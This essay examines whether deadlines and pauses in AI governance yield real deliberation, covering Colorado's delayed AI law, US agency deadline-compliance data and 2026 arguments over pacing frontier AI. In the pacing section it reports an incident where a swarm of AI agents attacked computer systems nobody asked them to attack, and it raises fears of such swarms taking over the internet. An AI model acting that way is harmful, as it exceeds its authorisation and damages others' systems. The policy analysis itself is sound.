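# Do deadlines and pauses in AI governance produce the deliberation they promise?

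## What deadlines and pauses are, and how deliberation can be measured

A deadline is a date by which somebody must decide or act. A pause is a temporary halt, either to an activity or to making rules about it, and a formal pause is usually called a moratorium. Lawmakers, scientists and companies have turned to both in dealing with artificial intelligence, and they tend to defend both by promising that the eventual decision will be better thought through. Deliberation here means that officials observably work on a decision by gathering evidence, comparing alternatives, hearing from people outside government and changing the draft as a result.

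Colorado moved the start date of its AI law twice. In May 2024 it became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, according to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The law covered AI tools that play a substantial part in consequential decisions about people. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that August they agreed only to delay the law until June 30, 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). CFO Dive put the delay at about five months. A working group of lawmakers and officials from the governor's and attorney general's offices then tried to resolve the disagreement. On May 14, 2026, less than seven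 weeks before the 2024 law was due to take effect, Polis signed a replacement that applies from January 1, 2027, so the original never took effect.

The replacement law differs from the original, but it is unclear whether the extra time made it better considered. *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) explains that the new law drops the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, which the old law had placed on both developers and users of AI systems. The new law also drops impact assessments and risk-management programs, and it makes writing detailed rules mandatory, where the old law had left it optional. Perhaps two years of argument showed legislators that the first version would not work, or perhaps its opponents held out until it was replaced. One group that objected to the 2025 delay said at the time that it would reward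 "intransigence" in the negotiations, the trade outlet GovTech reported. Ropes & Gray trace the rewrite to scrutiny from the federal government and the governor, which is compatible with either explanation. The European Union also postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm CMS, that postponement came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties were due to apply.

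### Rulemaking and its deadlines

Legislatures seldom write technical rules themselves. They give an agency the power to write binding rules, through a process called rulemaking. In the ordinary American procedure under the Administrative Procedure Act, known as notice and comment, the agency publishes a draft, takes comments from the public, answers them and issues a final rule. This takes between one and two years on average, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018). An agency with "good cause" can instead issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and take comments afterwards. A deadline alone does not amount to good cause, but courts have accepted interim final rules where the deadline was very tight and the statute complicated.

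Most of the deadlines that matter here are statutory, meaning that a legislature writes them into law. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, for example, Congress gave the Coast Guard one year to set standards for devices that monitor the level and pressure in tanks. Agencies miss most of these deadlines, but they keep their power to act afterwards. Otherwise, as Wu (2025) points out in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, a reluctant agency could escape an unwelcome task by waiting for the date to pass. A statutory deadline makes it much easier for people harmed by a delay to sue, because without one the law requires only that the agency act within a "reasonable time", which judges interpret generously. A court can then set a new date, known as a judicial deadline, and order the agency to decide, but it cannot dictate the decision. In 1984, a federal court in Washington found that the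 Environmental Protection Agency was six years late with a set of regulations, called the delay "egregious" and imposed a new timetable. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos, 2023) describes many such cases.

Presidents also set deadlines by executive order, though ordinarily nobody can enforce these in court. Agencies even set deadlines for themselves in their own regulations, which seems odd at first because most courts that have considered the question treat those deadlines as binding. Mastrodimos offers two explanations, neither of which has much to do with deliberation. Officials may want to lock in a policy before a new administration arrives, or they may want companies to expect enforcement and comply without the agency having to act against them.

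A deadline also needs a default outcome, which is what happens if the date passes without a decision. Often nothing happens, apart from a possible lawsuit, but Congress sometimes specifies a consequence in what American lawyers call a hammer provision. Under a 1984 hazardous-waste law, certain methods of disposal would become illegal if the agency failed to regulate them in time. Under a 1990 food-labeling law, the agency's proposed rules would become final if it ran late. Similarly, Colorado's start date formally set when companies' duties began, but in practice it was also a deadline for legislators, because without a new vote the 2024 law would have applied as written.

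### A pause on a technology and a pause on its rules

A government can pause a technology or pause the making of rules about it, and the two have opposite effects. Pausing a technology stops the activity while rule-writers catch up. The delay burdens people who want to use the technology, so they have a reason to press for a rule that would let them start again. If the government pauses the making of rules instead, the activity continues, and the delay burdens the people a rule would have protected. Companies that prefer no rule then have a strong reason to let the pause run and ask for another.

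Pauses on rules are an established tool in the United States. *Regulatory Moratoria* (Watts, 2012) counted at least nine states that froze rulemaking in some form between 2008 and 2011. At the federal level, every president from Reagan to Obama ordered a short freeze on taking office to review the rules left by the previous administration, except George H. W. Bush, who imposed a freeze in his last year instead. Watts calls the short freezes "soft" moratoria and considers them defensible because they let newly elected officials bring rulemaking into line with their policies. Watts warns against "hard" moratoria, which last a year or more, because they create prolonged confusion about what the law will be and reflect a bias against regulation as such. That judgment seems right as far as deliberation goes, since a new administration that spends a few months reviewing its predecessor's drafts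 has a definite task, while a general year-long freeze may have no such task.

A current AI proposal falls into this category. In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft bill that would preempt, or override, state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also sets out a federal framework, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) notes, so it would not freeze all AI rules. But states could not add their own rules on AI development during those three years, while development continued. One safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

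The law on when an agency may put off a decision covers both pauses and deadlines. In *The Law of Not Now*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2014) argue that agencies may generally defer decisions for reasons of timing, unless Congress has set a deadline or the delay evades the statute. They find the question harder when a moratorium is politically motivated, and harder still when an agency cannot both meet its deadline and reason properly about the decision.

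### Timing rules and the case for them

Legal scholars group deadlines, pauses, waiting periods and expiry dates together. Posner and Gersen (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, named them timing rules, meaning restrictions on when legislatures and agencies may or must act. They argue that timing determines whether a law's benefits arrive sooner or later, and so which groups and officials gain from it. They also think lawmakers should use timing rules to "mitigate deliberative pathologies", or predictable faults in how institutions deliberate. Two such faults are haste, which a pause can roughly remedy, and drift, which a deadline can.

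The argument for deadlines is that they take away the option of leaving a question open. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission recommended changes to the Interior Department's environmental reviews of offshore drilling. The department opened a review in October 2011 and then did nothing further. More than six years later, a court held that it could not compel a decision because the law had never clearly required one. Alexander Hamilton made the classic version of the argument for deadlines when he defended the American Constitution's two-year limit on money for the army. Gersen (2007) relates in *Temporary Legislation* that Hamilton expected the limit to oblige legislators "to deliberate upon the propriety of keeping a military force on foot", in a formal vote that their opponents could use to rouse the public. Gersen finds this plausible but far from certain, since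 legislators may examine a renewal less closely than a new law.

The case for a pause depends on what people learn during it. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) compares a law to an investment, because the cost of making it can't be recovered, its benefits are uncertain, and lawmakers can usually postpone it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a rule costs 60 to make and is worth 100 if a suspected danger is real, which has a probability of 70 percent, and nothing otherwise. Acting now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 60 = 10. Now suppose that waiting a year reduces the benefit by 20 but lets lawmakers find out for certain whether the danger is real. They then make the rule only if it is, so waiting is worth 0.7 × (80 − 60) = 14, which is more than acting now. But if they learn nothing during the year, the rule is worth 0.7 × 80 − 60 = −4 and is no longer worth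 making. And if waiting reduces the benefit by 30 instead of 20, it is worth only 7 even with perfect information, so they should act at once.

So the case for a pause depends on someone using it to learn something. A pause also keeps lawmakers from learning by putting a law into practice, a kind of learning that Parisi and colleagues include in an extension of their model. Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, add the risk that the crisis arrives before the rule. In their model, people also prepare more for a rule they expect soon than for one that seems far off, so the best date is earlier than it would be if lawmakers could ignore how people respond.

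### Six measures

Deliberation can't be observed directly, but there are signs that it took place. The most direct is new evidence, such as studies, data or test results that decision-makers did not have when the deadline period or pause began and that they rely on in the final decision. A second sign is a comparison of alternatives, which American agencies set out in a regulatory impact analysis, a written account of a rule's costs, benefits and alternatives. A third is public participation through comments, hearings and advisory groups, though its timing matters. An interim final rule may attract thousands of comments, but they arrive after the rule has taken effect.

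Changes between the draft and the final rule are evidence of whether any of this made a difference, but they need careful reading because a good first draft may need few changes and heavy changes may come from lobbying. Colorado's law changed enormously between 2024 and 2026, and we can't tell from the text alone whether deliberation or lobbying was the cause. A record of what the working group learned, which options it rejected, and why would be much better evidence.

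The remaining measures concern what happens after a rule is made. Survival in court is a useful guide to deliberation because American judges ask whether the agency examined the relevant data and explained its choice satisfactorily, but it is a poor guide if they review rushed rules more leniently. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, the standard empirical work on the subject, report that some courts do relax their review when there is a statutory deadline. Wu searched federal appeals decisions up to March 2024 and found that only two of 103 even suggested this. If Wu is right, courts hold rules with and without deadlines to nearly the same standard, though court records cover only the rules that somebody thought worth challenging. Later reversal is the noisiest measure, since a legislature may repeal a rule because it was badly made or because an election changed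 the majority.

None of these signs is enough on its own. A changed draft is a stronger sign of deliberation when new evidence on the record explains the change, and a decision's survival in court is a stronger sign when the agency also compared alternatives.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Lawmakers do not set deadlines at random, so comparing the quality of rules made with and without them is an unreliable way to measure their effect. Gersen and O'Connell found that only around eight percent of American rulemakings in their data had a statutory deadline. They also found that deadlines tend to fall on the more important rules, and that a handful of agencies receive the great majority of them. Congress often sets deadlines after a disaster or a scandal. For example, the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the financial crisis, called for more than 400 rules within a year. Difficult,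 contested rules are the most likely to have deadlines, and they would run into trouble with or without them.

Suppose courts strike down 30 percent of disputed rules and 5 percent of routine ones, whether or not the rule had a deadline. Suppose too that 80 of every 100 rules with a deadline are disputed, compared with 20 of every 100 without one.

| | Disputed rules struck down | Routine rules struck down | Total per 100 rules |
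|---|---|---|---|
| With a deadline | 24 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 25 |
| Without a deadline | 6 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 10 |

Rules with deadlines fail two and a half times as often because more of them are disputed, not because they have deadlines. This difference can also hide a benefit. If deadlines cut the failure rate of disputed rules from 30 to 20 percent, the overall rate for rules with deadlines would fall to 17 percent, still above the 10 percent for rules without them. Statisticians call this a selection problem, and the usual remedy is to compare disputed rules only with other disputed rules. That comparison is only as good as the researcher's information about which rules were disputed to begin with. It also leaves out rules that agencies never started because they had no deadline, since there is no text to judge.

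This problem is worse for pauses. People call for a halt when a technology already alarms them, so comparing paused technologies with the rest would mostly contrast alarming technologies with less alarming ones. There are also far fewer pauses than rules, too few for averages to mean much. Better evidence comes from following a single pause closely and checking what the people who asked for the time did with it.

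## Three views on whether deadlines and pauses improve decisions

The argument over slowing AI is largely about what people would do with the extra time. It grew much louder in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about pacing the frontier. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The frontier is the leading edge of those capabilities, and frontier models are those at or near it. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the letter asked the American government to support international work on the tools that pacing would require.

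People hold roughly three views. Some think a deadline or pause makes room for thought. Others think institutions miss their deadlines, rush to meet them, or waste the time a pause gives them. Still others think a date matters less than the conditions attached to it. Several writers hold parts of two of these views.

### The case that set time makes room for thought

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that extra time was of little use in 2023, when campaigners first called for a halt, but is valuable now. In 2023, he writes, the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers had almost no such behavior to study. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current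 models do show what can go wrong. Amodei believes a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if it gained even a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and researchers spent that time on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

Amodei has two reasons for wanting that time soon. The first is that AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

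Amodei adds that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate. This claim needs different evidence from the one about alignment research, because an AI company can choose to spend a slower year on safety experiments but can't make a legislature hold hearings or compare drafts. His plan does include a check on companies, since its first step is to give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments. The later steps are to coordinate among companies in democratic countries and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments.

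The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would use a pause mainly for diplomacy. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. That contradicts Amodei's hope that a year or two would do a great deal. If Lifland is right, an American pause that ends without a treaty would achieve rather little, however well researchers use it.

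Lifland and colleagues address the concern that such a pause could hand China the lead. They argue that a domestic slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because those companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American methods, and a slowdown would leave both the outputs and the methods less advanced. This seems right, but the effect weakens as Chinese companies catch up.

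A company could also pause alone and see whether others follow. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes a version in which a leading company announces that it has stopped training frontier models, and perhaps smaller-scale capabilities research. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals, and offers to strengthen the definition later with other companies and countries. Its researchers move to alignment or product work instead of losing their jobs. If nobody else pauses, the company resumes training.

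Irving's plan therefore has a default outcome, which many calls for a pause lack. But the company would still have to judge whether its rivals had followed, and they might stop only in part or falsely claim to have stopped. Irving raises the same difficulty against the alternative, in which companies promise to pause if others do. He says this would require them to act on ambiguous evidence about one another's behavior, which companies tend not to do. A company that had already paused would face the same problem when deciding whether to restart. It also matters where the researchers go, since only those who move to alignment are doing the work that justifies the pause.

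Amodei's reasoning about 2023 can also support waiting longer. The researcher Tom Davidson argued in an online discussion that a pause would be much more beneficial, plausibly ten times as much, once AI can help solve the problems that people want to work on during it. Offered an international pause now or one in two years, Davidson would take the later one. If the tenfold figure is right, waiting makes sense as long as a later pause is more than a tenth as likely as one now. A later pause might not meet that threshold, because by then AI may be so profitable, or so important to national security, that nobody can stop it. Governments may also not have to choose between the two, because an early pause could establish the inspection arrangements that a later one would need. Davidson concedes that quibbling about timing might do harm if it made any pause less likely.

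All these proposals assume that development can start again. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of an extremely long halt is low because people will not forget such a useful technology. She compares refusing to pause for fear of never restarting to being on fire and not letting anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She also thinks this refusal reflects an odd distrust of the future, as if people today were so much better at deciding than people later that they should make large sacrifices to keep the decision for themselves. She considers the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of regulating too little.

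Her claims about restarting and about the stakes support each other, as some invented figures show. Suppose a good outcome from AI is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 10 percent. Going ahead is then worth 80, and pausing is worth 90 if development is certain to restart. If never restarting would be as bad as a catastrophe, pausing is still better as long as the chance of never restarting is below about 11 percent. If a world without advanced AI is worth 50, that limit rises to 25 percent.

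In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous critic wolajacy (2026) disputes both the probability and the value. wolajacy holds that never developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. wolajacy also argues that recent progress depends on investment that sustains itself while markets remain confident. A pause would break that confidence and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest, leaving progress to depend on the slow improvement of computer chips. This argument is more specific than Grace's because it gives a mechanism by which a temporary halt could become a very long one. But an AI winter is not permanent, and Grace's claim is about whether people would ever come back.

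### The case that institutions miss, rush or waste the time

American agencies miss most of the deadlines that Congress sets for them, and the speed of AI makes it harder to keep up. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) points out that legislating becomes difficult when a bill takes longer to pass than a company takes to produce a new generation of models. Some bills in Congress would rely on regular reports for "continuous oversight", but Leicht wonders what might go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027, since officials could meet every deadline, for legislation or for reports, and still act too late.

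Leicht is no more hopeful about pausing AI development. He thinks halting and then resuming from a worse position would be a "blunder". He argued this at length in an earlier essay, "Press Play to Continue", which *contra leicht on ai pauses* summarizes in order to attack it. In the critic's account, Leicht treats a pause as a fresh draw from all the ways AI development might go. He thinks the present draw is better than average because several developers compete without any one dominating, liberal democracies control the supply of advanced chips, and there is little "compute overhang", or accumulated unused computing power that would let a company make a sudden leap. A halt could create such an overhang if factories kept making chips while nobody used them to train larger models.

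The strength of this argument depends on how long the pause lasts. Six months would hardly change who makes advanced chips, though ten years might. The argument also assumes that nothing useful happens during the pause, but people who spend it on safety research would be in a better position when they restart.

Leicht's political argument does not depend on the pause's length in the same way. He expects a pause to appeal to the more radical wings of both American parties but not to politicians in the center. In his view, a pause that Congress could pass would therefore reflect concerns other than the risk of catastrophe, and it would lack essential parts such as export controls or limits on the models companies use internally. A commenter on *contra leicht on ai pauses* replied that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a moratorium on data centers would also ban exports of advanced American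 AI chips to countries without comparable protections. So at least one of the missing parts can get into a populist bill, although passing a provision is much harder than drafting it.

The blogger Scott Alexander favors a pause that everyone joins but opposes demands that one company or country stop alone. He calls such demands SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and defines them as having "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". His essay, "Against SURA", is quoted and summarized by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander divides strategies into Plan A, which works toward a global pause, and Plan C, which is everything else. He thinks Plan A is best but probably won't happen, so a large share of the good outcomes must come through Plan C. Plan C depends on companies and staff who take alignment seriously, and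 they would have no influence over the most advanced models if they all stopped or resigned.

Alexander does see value in extra time. In a later reply quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he says he has repeatedly called a mutual pause, including governments, his first choice. His second choice is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. Under Plan C, the time would come from a lead over rivals. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes the plan as the good companies building dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, then working to make it safer and holding it back until rivals are about to release their own. He objects that in practice this is the same as an openly domineering race, because both begin with people who consider themselves the good guys and therefore accelerate.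 Mowshowitz adds that by advancing capabilities, a company may gain months over its competitors but leave everyone, itself included, with fewer months before dangerous AI arrives.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, explains how a lead could allow a company to be more cautious. Monitoring and delay cost money, and a company can afford them if it is ahead of the others and has some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and all of them would take more risks. The AI firm Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. The argument is sound if the leaders would use their lead for safety and the others would keep training. It applies much more to a company that stops alone for a long time than to Irving's version, in which the company restarts if nobody follows, or to a pause that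 binds everyone.

*Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, makes fun of people who ignore the difference between a mutual pause and a unilateral one. A supporter proposes that the United States and China both stop training new models while people go on using the existing ones. The opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. The supporter would gladly discuss the real difficulties, which are that China might refuse, or agree and then cheat.

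Whether a pause binds everyone also affects which companies gain from it. The leaders lose ground if only they stop, as Decker says, but keep their lead if everyone does. Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, raised a related suspicion in June 2026 in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention*. He was responding to an Anthropic report that he read as a call for a worldwide pause. The company had confidentially filed to go public only days before. Hahn does not think this disqualifies the proposal, but he notes that the companies best placed to advocate a pause also have the most at stake in continued development, and he wants people to scrutinize any rules built around their preferences.

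Hahn mainly asks, "a pause toward what, exactly?" The report accepts that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but in his reading it specifies none of these. He calls such a pause "merely a deferral". He also suspects that AI is already changing how policymakers do research, how regulators reason about technical questions and how the next generation of experts learns. If heavy use of AI weakens their judgment, he argues, more time won't repair it. Hahn offers no measurements for this, but if he is right, the problem would get worse during a pause on frontier training, because officials would keep using the AI they already have.

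Muhammad Amir doubts that a pause would last long enough to matter. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Amir addresses a stronger proposal than a permanent global ban: a coordinated slowdown triggered by agreed risk thresholds and verified by inspectors. Each government would have to give up an advantage now without being able to confirm that its rivals had done the same. Inspectors can examine the centrifuges in a nuclear program, but Amir sees no equivalent for AI, whose ingredients are spread across the world economy. On this view, the pause would collapse as soon as one side suspected another of cheating.

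### The case that conditions matter more than the date

The obvious answer to Hahn's question is to set an exit condition in advance, meaning a test that must be met before development continues. The date then matters less, because people stop waiting when they have done the work, not after a set number of months.

Leicht comes close to this position in his November essay. He distinguishes three ways of pacing and thinks a lasting system would combine them in sequence. Input limits restrict the resources used to develop AI, above all computing power. Safety gates require developers to meet a safety standard before they go further. Speed limits cap progress over a given period. Only safety gates have a real exit condition, while the other two slow development whether or not anyone learns anything in the meantime.

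Leicht thinks this can be an advantage. He warns against confusing pacing with safety legislation, because a government could slow AI without placing heavy safety requirements on companies. The slower pace would give people who defend computer systems more time to react. Even someone who dislikes regulation might therefore support pacing. Without it, he thinks, AI will advance faster than anyone can respond, and politicians will react with a crackdown close to nationalization. His argument depends on time being useful in itself, so he agrees with Amodei more than his criticism of pauses suggests.

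Leicht writes that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, though companies could also game them fairly easily. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a detailed version that addresses part of this problem. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Companies would then shift computing power from research on new capabilities to serving customers and to safety research. In one illustration, the share going to capabilities research falls from 64 percent to 19 percent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a very rapid advance driven by AI that improves AI) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent disaster, so governments should spend it putting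 a more durable system in place, but nothing in the cap makes governments do this before the year is over.

Amodei puts more weight on safety gates. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines legislation that includes risk assessments and independent testing. The government could block a model's release, or its training and internal use, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, but it would have to follow a well-defined administrative process so that such decisions were not arbitrary or secret. Lifland supports giving the government this power but opposes making it the main way to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project argues that, at least for now, pacing should not be based on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. It prefers caps on the computing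 power that companies use for AI research.

Part of the dispute is about who can judge risk. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) separates three things that safe development needs: progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development when necessary. A safety gate makes restraint depend on evaluating risk, which Lifland thinks can't be done without contested judgment calls, given the current state of the science. An auditor who enforces a cap only has to measure computing power, which is much easier, but that doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. A cap would therefore slow a company with excellent safety work as much as a careless one. Gates seem better suited to a later stage, when evaluators can defend their judgments, which fits Leicht's suggestion to use the methods in sequence.

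Amodei also proposes a waiting period during which companies could not use a much more capable new model to help build its successors. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer period, since the project's model suggests that this one would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. A waiting period is effectively a date, because it ends after 60 or 90 days whatever anyone has found. The agency's power to extend it could make it more like a gate, if the law specifies what the agency should look for.

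Amodei does not want governments to slow their own rulemaking in exchange. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, which is nearly the opposite of what the Obernolte–Trahan draft bill would do.

Amir instead looks for conditions that countries would want to meet whatever their rivals did. A rule that a human must authorize any use of lethal force protects the army that follows it from its own machines. A direct line between governments helps both sides avoid a war that neither wants. Such measures might last where a pause would not, but they wouldn't slow the growth of AI capabilities or give anyone more time to think about it.

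### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to three questions of fact, one of which is whether dates hold. A deadline fails if the decision comes late. A pause can fail by ending too soon, as Amir expects when rivals distrust one another, or by never ending, as wolajacy fears. Both could be right about different pauses. A voluntary halt among competitors is likely to end early because any of them can end it, while a legal ban with no exit condition is more likely to continue because lifting it requires a majority. Grace is confident that people will return to a valuable technology, which is most plausible where the law already sets out how they can do so.

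Another question is whether time pressure makes the result worse. Leicht thinks that if incidents continue and nobody has prepared a good way to pace AI, politicians will resort to a blunt one and shut down a company or two or ban new models. This is an argument for preparing early and perhaps, in Hamilton's spirit, for deadlines that force people to prepare. But officials with a close deadline may skip the comments and comparisons that would have improved the rule. People also disagree about how much hurry is necessary. Amodei fears that severe damage could be possible within a year, while Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. Both could be right, since they are talking about harms of different sizes. A legislature might then need quick rules against cyberattacks and slower ones for other harms.

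Finally, people disagree about whether anyone would use a pause well. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a post by a supporter of pausing who became warier after talking with a contributor to Anima Labs, argues that plans to do the science during a pause fail. A commenter replied that the necessary steps seem possible with a great deal of political will, and that people would want to restart once they had good reason to trust the AI. Both views are predictions about how researchers and governments would behave, so the records of past pauses are better evidence.

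## How often American agencies meet deadlines set by law

Researchers have much more data on deadlines than on pauses, most of it from the United States, and it shows that agencies are late more often than not. Atherley (2015) wrote *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. Using the Unified Agenda, the federal government's regular list of rules that agencies are preparing, Atherley found more than 4,320 statutory deadlines across 58 agencies from 1995 to 2014. Only 2,684 of them had enough information to tell whether the agency had acted in time. Agencies met 47.4 percent of those and missed a little over 1,400. The study's conclusion puts the number missed at nearly 1,300, apparently by mistake, since that is about how many the agencies met.

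Atherley resolved most doubts in the agencies' favor. An interim final rule counted as a finished rule, and where the Agenda gave only a month, Atherley assumed that the agency had acted on the 1st and that the deadline fell on the 15th. The true rate for deadlines with usable information is therefore probably a little below 47 percent. The deadlines without usable information add more uncertainty. The overall rate would be about 29 percent if agencies met none of them and about 67 percent if they met all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing information makes the 47 percent figure less precise than it looks.

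The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Departments of Health and Human Services, Transportation, and Commerce together faced just over half of the deadlines. The EPA met 64.5 percent of its deadlines and the Interior Department 63 percent, while Transportation, Agriculture, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security each met between 39 and 41 percent. Rates also varied over time. The EPA met 76 percent of its deadlines between 1996 and 2000 but only 40 percent between 2009 and 2012. Across all agencies, the rate was above 70 percent in 2000 and below 35 percent in 2011, although the two years had similar numbers of deadlines (188 and 180). Most of the 2011 deadlines came from two large laws, the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank Act, so the difficulty of the rules probably mattered more than their number.

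How punctual an agency looks depends on which deadlines a researcher counts. In Atherley's data, the EPA is the most punctual of the ten agencies with the most deadlines. Yet Wu reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found the EPA late with 256 of 338 actions required under the Clean Air Act, or 76 percent. The auditors looked at one demanding set of amendments from 1990, whereas Atherley looked at all of the EPA's rules from 1995 on. Atherley roughly estimates that agencies in general met fewer than 21 percent of their deadlines before 1995. Atherley also cites the advocacy group Public Citizen, which examined 159 rules with deadlines in 2011 and found agencies late with 78 percent of them. That is much worse than the twenty-year average, but 2011 was an unusually bad year.

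Agencies finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, according to a calculation by Gersen and O'Connell that Wu cites. The average was 508 days for significant rules, which are those likely to affect the economy by at least $100 million or to have other considerable effects. These averages can't include the worst failures, the rules that agencies never finished, because those rules have no completion date.

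### Deadlines set by courts

Agencies meet judicial deadlines much more often than statutory ones. Atherley found just under 600 judicial deadlines in the same period, and agencies met nearly 80 percent of them. But more than 500 of these applied to the Interior Department and the EPA, which were also the best at meeting statutory deadlines, so comparing 80 percent with 47 percent exaggerates the difference. The EPA met nearly 90 percent of its judicial deadlines and 64.5 percent of its statutory ones. The Fish and Wildlife Service, which had most of Interior's judicial deadlines, met about 81 percent of them, while the whole department met 63 percent of its statutory deadlines. These gaps, roughly 18 to 25 points, are still large. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration was an exception, meeting only 46 percent of its 26 judicial deadlines.

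Courts also tend to set deadlines only after long delays. In July 1993, a labor union and Public Citizen asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to limit workers' exposure to hexavalent chromium, a hazardous industrial chemical. The agency began work on a rule but made little progress for almost a decade. After a court ordered it to proceed, the agency agreed to a timetable in 2002 and met both deadlines, publishing the final rule in February 2006. This counts as perfect compliance, even though the rule came more than twelve years after the petition.

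The same regulatory project can count as both a missed statutory deadline and a met judicial one. *The Lost World of Administrative Law* (Farber and O'Connell, 2014) recounts that the Food and Drug Administration proposed a set of food safety rules in January 2013, exactly a year after the statutory deadline. The agency had missed other deadlines under the same law, and that April a judge ordered it to propose new dates that it would meet. An agency that helps choose its new date after years of preparatory work has an easier task than one that starts from nothing on a date Congress picked. The high compliance rate for judicial deadlines therefore measures how often agencies meet a later date after missing the original one.

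### Rules that never appear

Most laws that let an agency write rules contain no deadline, so a count of deadlines leaves them out. Yackee and Yackee (2016), in *From Legislation to Regulation*, instead identified 390 statutes from 1947 to 1987 that gave the Interior Department new power to make rules. They then searched for rules proposed by 1990 that cited those statutes as their authority. Only 160 of the statutes (41 percent) led to at least one final rule.

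Most of the statutes said that the department "may" make rules, which leaves the choice to the agency, and 36 percent of those led to a rule. Of the 72 statutes that ordered the department to make rules, 63 percent led to one. The 59 percent of all statutes that led to no rule is therefore too high a measure of how often the department disobeyed Congress. Even so, the department failed to carry out more than a third of its orders, some of which had gone unanswered for 20 years or more.

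Allowing the department more time barely changed the result. When Yackee and Yackee looked only at statutes passed by 1980, which gave it at least ten years to propose a rule, the overall share rose by just one point, to 42 percent. About 80 percent of the department's proposals became final rules, so most of the failures happened before it had proposed anything. The study covers one department and ends in 1990, though that department's work is unusually varied, from national parks to mining.

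When the department did act, it typically took a little over a year and a half to publish its first proposal. In a letter to the federal government about its review of new rules, Gersen and O'Connell calculated that agencies took an average of 453 days to turn a proposed rule into a final one between 1983 and 2008. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 401 days for the same stage. The average is probably higher because a few rules take very long.

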